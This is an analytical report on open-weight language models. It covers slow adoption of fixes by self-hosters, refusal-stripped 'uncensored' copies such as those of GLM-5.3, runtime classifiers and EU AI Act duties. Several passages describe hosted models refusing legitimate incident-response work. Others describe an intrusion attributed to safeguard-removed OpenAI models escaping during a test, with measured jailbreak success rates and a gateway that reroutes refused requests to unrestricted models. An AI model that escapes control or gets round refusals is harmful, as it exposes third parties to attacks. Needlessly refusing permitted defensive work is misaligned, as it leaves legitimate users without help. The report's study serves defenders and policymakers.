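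It is hard to check whether a copy of a model is up to date, since the model's name often doesn't show its version. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, found 148 naming practices among 52,227 language models. In 41% of cases where someone changed the weights, neither the name nor the documentation reflected the change. An operator who reads about a safety fix may therefore be unable to tell from the name whether a copy includes it.

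Ollama has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues saw "llama3:latest" and "mistral:latest" on almost every day of their scan. But "latest" refers to the version that was current when the operator downloaded it, so two servers that list the same name can have different files.

Unclear names also limit what researchers can measure. Banyongrakkul and colleagues detected changes by model name, but only 16% of the 539 models they tracked had a version marker in the name. If a developer corrected a model without renaming it, the projects that used it would appear unchanged. The 14.4% figure therefore omits an unknown number of updates that reached projects without a code change. This also makes the comparison with libraries somewhat uneven, since 39% of the library changes were version updates, which have no visible equivalent for models.

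A fix can also stall before it reaches Hugging Face. Many developers keep training code and scripts on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face, with no automatic link between the two. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their GitHub repositories* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) studied 325 model families and found that updates lagged between the sites by about 16 days on average, and that some improvements made on one site never reached the other. The study matched periods of activity and did not trace individual fixes, so the lag is only a rough guide to how long a particular correction would take.

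### How quickly operators install fixes

The closest evidence on uptake among self-hosters comes from security fixes to Ollama itself. Xu and colleagues recorded the software version at each address. For each of five known flaws, they took all the addresses running a version from before the fix and checked them again on the last day of the scan, in February 2026. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still online with an outdated version.

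Three of the fixes came out in 2024, so the more diligent operators had probably installed them before the scan began. But the researchers tracked the two 2025 fixes from the day of release, and the upgrade rate for those was also no higher than 2.90%.

The share of outdated servers still fell. For one flaw it went from 55% to 24% in seven months, but most of this drop came from turnover rather than patching. For example, suppose 100 servers all have an old version. A year later, 60 have gone, 38 are unchanged and 2 have upgraded, while 60 new servers have arrived, 50 of them with the new version. The share of outdated servers has dropped from 100% to 48%, although only two operators installed the fix.

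The true upgrade rate is probably somewhat higher than the study measured. The study would count an operator who installed the fix and also got a new address as one server disappearing and another appearing, not as an upgrade. Some servers may also be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, the last release before the fix for a serious flaw that let attackers run their own code. A decoy meant to look vulnerable to that flaw would use this version, and its operator would not want to upgrade it.

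Operators also need to know that an update matters. In February 2026 Ollama fixed a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, but it did not label the release as a security update. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the researcher who found the flaw asked the organisation that runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to list it and received no reply, and the flaw was not listed until 1 May. Security scanners rely on that catalogue, so even careful operators had no warning until then.

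Slow patching is common in ordinary software too. Log4j is a Java component that programs use to record events. The discovery of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in it, caused alarm around the world in December 2021. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025, some 40 million, still contained the flaw, mostly because developers chose a version once and never looked at it again, or used another component without knowing that it included Log4j.

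Large organisations with security teams also leave many known flaws unfixed. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on an annual report about data breaches. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion records of fixes to the report over four editions.

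These percentages are not directly comparable, because Sonatype counted downloads, Verizon counted flaws, and Xu and colleagues counted addresses. But they give a rough idea of what to expect when a fix is free and the danger is well known.

People who run their own copies of a model would probably adopt a safety fix more slowly than Log4j users adopted its patch. The patched version of Log4j did the same job as the old one, but a corrected model may answer ordinary questions differently, so a careful deployer has to test the whole application again. Deployers also have less to lose by waiting, because the harm from a model's bad answer usually falls on someone else, whereas the Log4Shell vulnerability exposed a company's own systems to attack.

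Users might adopt a safety fix faster if the developer included it in a more capable model, because people do switch to new models that are clearly better. The number of different models on exposed Ollama servers tripled during the year of Xu and colleagues' scan. The developer would still have to avoid a backlash like the one against Stable Diffusion 2.0.

No published study appears to have measured what share of an open-weight model's deployments adopted a safety fix. The evidence on Ollama concerns the serving software, and the evidence on GitHub projects concerns model changes made for any reason. Researchers could probably measure adoption directly by repeating a scan like Xu and colleagues' after a developer released corrected weights, and counting how many servers listed the old and new files. The scan would cover only exposed servers, but hosts could report when they switched, and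 repositories could publish daily downloads of both versions.

### When defenders want fewer refusals

Some self-hosters have good reasons not to install a fix that makes a model refuse more. In the July 2026 breach, a system of AI agents attacked Hugging Face and left a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly. To work out what the agents had done, the security team tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

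Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and it completed the analysis. Hugging Face estimates that using AI this way cut the work from days to hours. Self-hosting also kept the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log inside the company.

The attackers faced no such obstacle. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the intrusion. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes the intrusion as an accidental escape during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards.

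GLM-5.2 has trained-in refusals, although Cisco Talos calls it "unconstrained". The lack of an outside company's filter between the team and the model probably helped most. Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, with its own computing infrastructure and staff who work with open models every day. A small company in the same position might have had to wait for a provider to approve an exception.

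The episode is one case, and Hugging Face explicitly says it is not presenting it as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an emergency.

Some deployers may have good reason not to adopt a safety fix. If Zhipu released a version of GLM-5.2 that declined to discuss attack code, an incident response team would be right to keep the old one, while a company with a public chatbot would do better to switch. A scan that found both on the old version would not show whether they had kept it through good judgement or neglect. The incident response team would also need different safeguards than the chatbot company, such as strict limits on who can use the model and a record of what they ask it.

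Cisco Talos similarly argues that organisations should control their own safeguards instead of having them imposed from outside. One of its suggestions is a gateway that detects when a hosted model refuses a request and automatically sends the request to a less restricted model that the organisation runs itself. This could save a security team hours in an emergency. But if a company used the gateway for all its staff, every request that the provider's safeguards blocked would go to a model without them, including requests the provider was right to block.

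## GLM-5.3 and the spread of uncensored copies

Hugging Face's security team got the help it needed from GLM-5.2 with the model's trained-in refusals intact. Many other people want the refusals removed, and more than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have published uncensored models. GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, is a well-documented case. Its developer delayed releasing the weights to strengthen the safeguards, and outside testers later measured how well the refusals held.

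### The delayed release

Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as...* reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing and hardening because it considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, but according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, this ability "developed faster than we expected" during further training on the same base as GLM-5.2.

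The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's subscriptions and API from the start, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users.

Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training would come with the download. When Zhipu announced the model, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

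Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, and points out that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. The same day, Unsloth, which compresses popular models, posted a set of compressed versions of GLM-5.3. The smallest is 217 GB, compared with 1,508 GB for the full model, and a better one of 467 GB just fits on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* includes ready-made commands for running the model in llama.cpp.

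By 6 September, the model card showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tunes. The download count is a poor guide to the number of users because many downloads were probably partial or automated. If all the downloads had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out hundreds of petabytes in nine days.

The model card lists suitable serving software and detailed settings for reproducing benchmark scores, but it recommends no runtime safeguards. DeepSeek at least published its review prompt and advised deployers to build something similar.

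GLM-5.3's licence contains one safety requirement. A company that hosts the model for others must pass a safety review by Zhipu before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months. Zhipu sets the scope of the review, so it could ask for a classifier or abuse monitoring. But the revenue threshold is 500 times the one in Kimi K3's licence, and only the largest cloud companies exceed it. Smaller hosts, self-hosters and people who publish derivatives need no review, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence without this clause.

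### Anthropic's measurements

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published tests of the original and of their own version, from which they had removed the refusals. According to the summary in Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), the original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the modified version refused 2% to 12% and performed no worse on science questions.

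In a separate test, the researchers tried to get the model to carry out simulated attacks, with 50 runs per method. The original version complied in 64% of runs when given a cover story, and in 92% with a technique that requires more control over the model's input than Anthropic's API allows. The modified version complied every time. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the cover story, but the researchers couldn't try the other two methods with an ordinary customer's access to Claude, so the contrast between the models is partly due to Anthropic's control over access.

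Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time, at a cost of roughly $4,400, to remove the refusals, and it estimates that an experienced team would spend about $1,200. Running the 467 GB version takes at least six H100 processors, which would cost about $47 an hour at the Microsoft rate mentioned earlier, so removing the refusals costs about as much as running the model for one to four days. That expense would be small for a criminal group that plans to use the model for weeks, but it might matter to a lone amateur, who would also need the skill. A free uncensored copy saves both of them the money and the work.

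Vonk notes that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" on 17 September and placed it about four months behind the best American models. This supports Anthropic's view of the model's ability but not its figures on refusals. The closest thing to a second measurement of refusals is an uploader's claim that an uncensored GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure is within Anthropic's range, but the uploader also has an interest in a low number.

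There is little public evidence of the damage that Anthropic and others feared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming forecasts, but less than six weeks had passed, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider records linking the model to the attack.

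### How much removal adds

Removing a model's refusals matters less if it rarely refuses. DeepSeek-R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts, so an uncensored version could raise that rate by at most about 14 percentage points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's results on safeguards and security as "mixed". GLM-5.2 did work through real attack code for Hugging Face, so an investigator with a similar job would have gained little from an uncensored copy.

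The difference between the original GLM-5.3 and an uncensored copy depends on how someone asks. The original will usually refuse a plainly harmful request that an uncensored copy will answer. But someone who invents a plausible cover story gets an answer from the original most of the time, and can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

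Long tasks give a model more chances to refuse. If an attack takes ten requests and the model must agree to all of them, a model that agrees to 64% of requests would complete the attack about 1% of the time, while one that agrees to 98% would complete it about 82% of the time. The true difference is probably smaller because refusals aren't independent, and a model that has accepted a cover story may keep accepting it. Still, someone who wants an AI agent to work unattended for hours has more to gain from an uncensored copy than someone who wants a single answer.

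Other tests also find that uncensored models comply with most or all harmful requests. In a 2026 pilot, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and collected nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were uncensored versions that third parties had put up for download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Overall, the 27 models refused outright 57% of the time.

The pilot used only single questions and no jailbreaks. Rewording requests to state a research purpose instead of a harmful one still raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Each model gave only about 90 answers on average, and the pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified, so the 100% result is consistent with a model that occasionally refuses.

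A larger study by Sokhansanj (2025) profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) cites the study and adds its own census. If about a quarter of unsafe requests still fail, "uncensored" in a model's name is not a reliable description. Compliance also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. A small model may comply with a request but lack the knowledge to answer it correctly, which makes it less dangerous than GLM-5.3 at the same compliance rate.

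### Hugging Face's policy and removals

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, or with an equivalent term, in July 2026. The platform's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy therefore depends on a model's purpose, and removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that it was designed for attacks.

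In early October, the platform took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A month later, the same uploader still offered another uncensored GLM-5.3 under a name that mentioned no purpose, and users had to accept conditions to get the files. The uploader also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing that model's refusals should not by itself restore the hacking ability that Moonshot reduced before release, though further training might.

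An uploader could comply with a rule that covered only advertised purposes by changing the model's name. Hugging Face did not apply its rule consistently even to names and descriptions. Another GLM-5.3 derivative remained online although it was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its makers claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

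Stokel-Walker thinks the matter has become more urgent since Nvidia moved to buy the platform. Nvidia sells the processors that many of these models run on, so it benefits when people use open models, including uncensored ones. It also has more to lose than a smaller company if one of them is used in a major attack. Either of these interests, or European platform law, could affect how the platform enforces its policy.

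### The case for publishing uncensored models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, calls refusals "censorship". Weidmann thinks removing them turns a model into just "an answering machine", with the user responsible for the questions. Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese report on the debate. This claim is hard to check because people who download a model don't have to say what they want it for.

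The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, advises such teams to keep an open model ready on their own machines. But this only partly supports the case for uncensored models, since the ordinary GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face's investigators. Researchers who study how refusals work, and teams that test defences with realistic attacks, have a better reason to want a model with its refusals removed.

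Woodward agrees that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone a finished copy through a popular website. The costs above support this distinction for large models, since needing $1,200 and an experienced team would be an obstacle for some people. Removing refusals from a small model is much cheaper, so taking down the finished copies would do less to limit access to uncensored models.

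Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, thinks the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, feels "a bit torn" and would like a middle way that lets people customise models without removing all their protections. For a security team, this might mean a version that discusses malware freely but still refuses to help with weapons. Someone could also remove the remaining refusals, so the middle way would mainly help people who want only a specialised tool.

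### A census of the copies

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published at least 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, by 10a Labs' count. Others repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies for ordinary computers.

The researchers searched the site for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30.3% as false matches, leaving 12,360 repositories, including 547 merged models and 178 datasets for making models comply.

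The researchers did not have anyone check a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, and they did not measure how many models it misclassified or how many the search missed. If one in ten of the originals were misclassified, the true number would be about 3,120. The search also missed uncensored models with unremarkable names, private copies, and Chinese repositories such as ModelScope. The totals are accurate enough to show that thousands of such models exist, but not to reliably detect small differences between groups.

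Uncensored copies have become much easier to make. Producers published about 89 originals a month before Weidmann's tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts that had produced one grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, and most had published only one model.

Three accounts made 52% of the uncensored copies, and the largest made 2,905. That account is partly automated, takes requests from the public, and has had about 3,000 discussions so far. Only 24% of producers also repackage models, and the researchers saw no sign that producers and repackagers coordinate.

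10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use these models. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. This category included tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is a loose description. No human checked the classification either, and some hacking tools may belong to people who test systems with permission. The rest, such as general chatbots and document-processing tools, could serve good or bad purposes.

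Most of these applications probably have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each. A few popular ones could account for much of the use, and the number of malicious applications doesn't show what share of users they have.

### Removing an original or its copies

When Hugging Face deletes one original, an average of 2.4 compressed copies stay up under other accounts. One well-known producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the rest had about two each. Deletion therefore achieves least against the models that people copy most. It also doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded or copies in Ollama's own library.

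The table uses the census figures to compare three actions on Hugging Face. It leaves out merged models and datasets.

| Action | Repositories removed | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one average original | 1 | 2.4 copies of it |
| Delete all originals | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| Delete the uncensored copies of three accounts | 4,205 | 7,430 |

Acting on three accounts would thus remove more repositories than acting on all thousand-plus producers. But all 3,471 originals would remain, and anyone could compress them again. Many would also still have a copy from another account. If an original has two copies, each with an independent 52% chance of coming from the three accounts, it would lose both only about 27% of the time.

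The gap would last until others took over the work. At least 1,011 accounts have repackaged uncensored models, and compressing a model takes little skill. But running an automated service that handles thousands of requests takes time and computing power, and perhaps nobody would want to replace the largest account for a while. Meanwhile, a hobbyist who wanted a particular model would have to compress it themselves or choose another.

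A milder option is for the large accounts to stop compressing models tagged as uncensored. They could do this without Hugging Face's help and keep serving everyone else. According to 10a Labs, uncensored models make up 80% of the largest account's output and 6% of the third-largest's. The 6% conflicts with the rest of the data, which show 364 uncensored copies among the third account's more than 26,000 models, or about 1.4%. The 80% may also be too high, in which case banning the largest account would remove many ordinary models too.

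Triangle104, one of the three accounts, had made 936 of the copies before it disappeared from Hugging Face, after the researchers had collected their data. They write that copies of its models persist elsewhere but don't measure how many. A researcher could check how many of the 936 still have an equivalent under another account, and whether application builders switched to those equivalents.

For applications, Ollama's library may matter more than either producers or copiers. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powered 499 of the 1,643 applications, mainly because Ollama users can install it with a single command. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before Weidmann's tool came out, as more models became available through Ollama. If Ollama removed or relabelled Dolphin, builders would have to seek it out, though existing installations would keep working.

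The census also describes small models better than large ones. About 41% of its entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. It also ended months before GLM-5.3 came out. Few people can modify a model as large as GLM-5.3 or afford to store many versions of it, so deleting one uncensored copy might reduce the supply more than the census average suggests.

### Services that sell uncensored models

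Some companies run uncensored models for paying customers, who then don't need a powerful computer. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including uncensored ones and ordinary ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It commissioned one of the uncensored models from the creator of Dolphin, and that model reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. It also sells an uncensored version of GLM-4.7 Flash, an earlier and smaller Zhipu model.

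The model the company commissioned also became available as free copies. Volunteers repackaged it 73 times on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories use either that model or Venice's API. The repositories range from coding assistants to at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. If a ban on free copies left services like Venice alone, uncensored models would become slightly less private and slightly more expensive, but someone could still try one for a few cents.

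A paid service can still run every runtime safeguard that an ordinary host can, even if the model's refusals have been removed. One service that advertises unrestricted access always blocks self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and lets customers choose other categories to block. It also sells companies a separate system for enforcing their own rules and recording decisions. These companies want to replace the developer's rules with their own.

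### Runtime safeguards on modified copies

A companion classifier catches the same share of harmful requests in front of an uncensored copy as in front of the original, but more of the requests it misses get answered, because the copy refuses very little. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. About 1% would get through with an original that refuses 90% of plain harmful requests, compared with about 9% with a copy that refuses 7%.

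Activation-level safeguards are less certain to work. Conditional steering pushes a model toward refusal, so it may fail on a copy whose maker has altered that behaviour. A probe is more likely to work because it only has to detect a request's topic, such as malware, which the model must still represent in order to answer. Separate software can then do the blocking. As with other derivatives, though, the probe's old threshold may no longer fit. Another obstacle is that the plug-ins IBM and AISI released for reading and changing activations are for vLLM, while many compressed copies are meant for llama.cpp and Ollama.

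The larger obstacle is that people who pick an uncensored model for private use have usually done so to avoid being blocked, so they have no reason to install another safeguard that blocks the same requests. Application builders may have a reason to install one. A company might want a model that discusses violence frankly with crime writers but still need to block requests for self-harm instructions. A classifier with adjustable categories suits this purpose better than the original model's refusals.

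Other deployers may have unknowingly weakened refusals through the kind of harmless fine-tuning that Casper and colleagues warn about. The maker of a legal or medical model has no reason to tag it as uncensored, so a search like 10a Labs' would miss it, as would a takedown policy based on names and stated purposes. A hospital or law firm using the model may assume that the original developer's safety training still applies.

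These deployers would have no objection to a runtime safeguard. They could test the original and fine-tuned models on a set of harmful requests, and add a classifier if the fine-tuned model refused less often. A repository could run the same comparison when someone uploads a fine-tune and show the result on the model's page. GLM-5.3 had three listed fine-tunes nine days after its release, so testing them would have been a small job, though each test of a model that size needs a rack of expensive processors. Most fine-tunes are of much smaller models, and most of the expense of testing those would come from the number of uploads.

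## European law along the chain from developer to deployer

European Union law does not require every copy of an open-weight model to have a runtime safeguard. Developers, modifiers, hosts and application builders have different duties, most of which they can meet without such a safeguard.

Suppose company A, based outside the EU, trains a chat model and publishes the weights on a repository, along with a classifier that it recommends running with the model. B fine-tunes the weights for role-play and uploads the result under a new name, without the classifier. C hosts B's model and sells access to it. D builds a companion app on C's service and offers it to European consumers. A user in crisis asks the app about suicide methods, gets a detailed answer that A's classifier would have blocked, and suffers serious injuries.

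| Party | Main duty under the AI Act | Must the safeguard run? | Liability for the injury under the new product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the model is powerful enough | No, but A needs some effective protection against those risks | Uncertain |
| B, modifier | Probably none | No | Possible if B acts commercially |
| C, host | Probably none | No | Possible |
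| D, application builder | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Not for this kind of harm | Most likely |

### The developer's duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Uploading the weights to a public repository puts the model on the market, and the uploader, not the repository, is the provider.

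A is therefore a provider even though it is outside the EU. If A clearly excluded European use, a company that built the model into a product for Europe would become the model's provider instead.

Providers have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. None of these duties concerns runtime safeguards, but the exemption can leave the deployer less well informed, because the developer does not have to explain the model to companies that build on it.

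The European Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence, with its $20 million revenue threshold for hosts, probably doesn't qualify. GLM-5.3's is harder to classify because it requires a safety review only from very large hosts, and the Commission accepts some safety terms, provided they are proportionate and limit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

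A might try to use this allowance to make its classifier compulsory for anyone who serves the public. The guidelines don't address such a term. They refer to restricting use in risky "applications or domains", whereas A would be setting a condition on almost every public use. If the Commission rejected the term, A would lose the exemption and have to write more documentation, which is a small burden for a company that wants its safeguard to run. A would still have to find and pursue hosts that ignored the licence.

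### Models with systemic risk

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose A's model has 300 billion parameters and A trained it on 16.7 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives

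training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

so A has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line, which may be before training starts. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

A can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The legal standard is whether a model matches "the most advanced models", and those change over time, so a developer whose open model trails the best closed ones by several months has some grounds for this argument. But A's duties continue while the European Commission considers it. A's classifier does not exempt it from those duties either, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to treat a model as free of systemic risk.

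The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, calls for such a developer to adopt protections that suit the way it releases the model and that withstand pressure such as hostile fine-tuning. Its examples include cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, delaying the release of the weights, and offering tools that others can use to reduce the risks. A's classifier is such a tool, but B bypassed it by not copying it, so A would probably also need a protection inside the weights. The Code's duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them.

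The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the longer guidelines, developers who don't sign the Code instead submit a report on how they intend to comply with the Act.

Even full compliance might not have protected D's user. The Code focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A must also consider other large-scale risks, including those to public health, but nothing clearly requires it to prevent a role-play version of its model from answering one person's question about suicide.

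If A's protections are inadequate, the Commission can act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A fine would matter to A whether its model is open or closed. Restricting market access would do less against an open model, because it would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

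### Whether the modifier becomes a provider

B would take on a developer's duties only if it counted as the provider of a new model. The AI Act doesn't define when this happens, so the European Commission proposed a test based on compute. Under this test, a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

B falls far short of the threshold. If it fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, this takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations by the same rule of thumb. The threshold, a third of A's total, is 10²⁵ operations, about 55,000 times as many. B would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens to reach it. Leaving out the classifier adds no computation to B's total.

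B would also stay far below the threshold if it deliberately removed the model's refusals. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time to do this to GLM-5.3. If each processor had run continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak for an H100, the total would have been about 8 × 10²¹ operations. When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ operations, more than 400 times this estimate.

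The guidelines leave some room to argue that B is a provider anyway. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines describe the compute threshold as only "indicative". The law blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets this as a case-by-case assessment. Removing the refusals from a model that can plan cyberattacks could well change its systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

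The Commission has practical reasons for counting compute. Modifiers can estimate it, and the high threshold spares thousands of people who make harmless changes, such as improving a model's legal Italian. The guidelines acknowledge that few current modifications meet the test and describe it as mainly forward-looking. A modification that uses a great deal of compute will probably change a model significantly, but one that uses little compute can do so too. Removing safeguards, for example, takes very little compute and can greatly change what a model will do.

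The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the threshold, with a possible exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name, as B does. The guidelines make large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This reasoning suggests that A should plan for modifications like B's when it decides whether and how to release the weights, because it can easily foresee that someone will leave out its classifier or train away its refusals.

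If B did become a provider, its duties would cover only its own modification. But for a model with systemic risk, B would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of its version, so it would need a good reason to leave the classifier out. These duties would be harder to enforce against the more than a thousand accounts that publish uncensored models. Many are probably run by hobbyists, and the Act's definition of putting a model on the market requires a commercial activity, so some of them may fall outside it however much compute they use.

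### The host

C could run A's classifier more easily than anyone else in the chain, but the AI Act gives it no clear duty to do so. C did not develop the model, and selling access to a model that someone else has already put on the market doesn't normally make C the provider. C could become the provider if it commissioned a model and sold it under its own name, as Venice did with one of its uncensored models.

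C may acquire a duty through its customers. If D's application is high-risk (a category described below), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires D and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help D needs to comply with the Act. D could use this agreement to obtain a filter or access to activations. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open.

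### The application builder

The Act uses "deployer" for someone who uses an AI system professionally. D builds the app and markets it under its own name, so D is the provider of an AI system, while A is the provider of a model.

D's main duty is to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. It would not have helped the injured user, who presumably knew the companion was a chatbot.

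Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants or that schools use to grade students. Their providers must identify risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take suitable measures against them. A runtime filter is an obvious measure for a chatbot, though the Act doesn't prescribe one. A companion app is not normally high-risk. However, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft Commission guidance would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not rule out high-risk uses. D might therefore come under these rules by accident if it advertised help with "any task at work".

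The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The table combines the dates listed by the law firm Cooley with those in other EU laws discussed below.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those models; duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI |
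| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited software vulnerabilities |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on certain sexual deepfake systems; machine-readable marking of output from generators already on the market |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education |
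| 11 December 2027 | Remaining cybersecurity duties for software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for high-risk systems already in use by public authorities |

A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes its design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore avoid them for years. It is unclear whether moving such a tool from a filtered host to an unfiltered one would count as a significant change, although the move could affect safety more than a complete redesign of the user interface.

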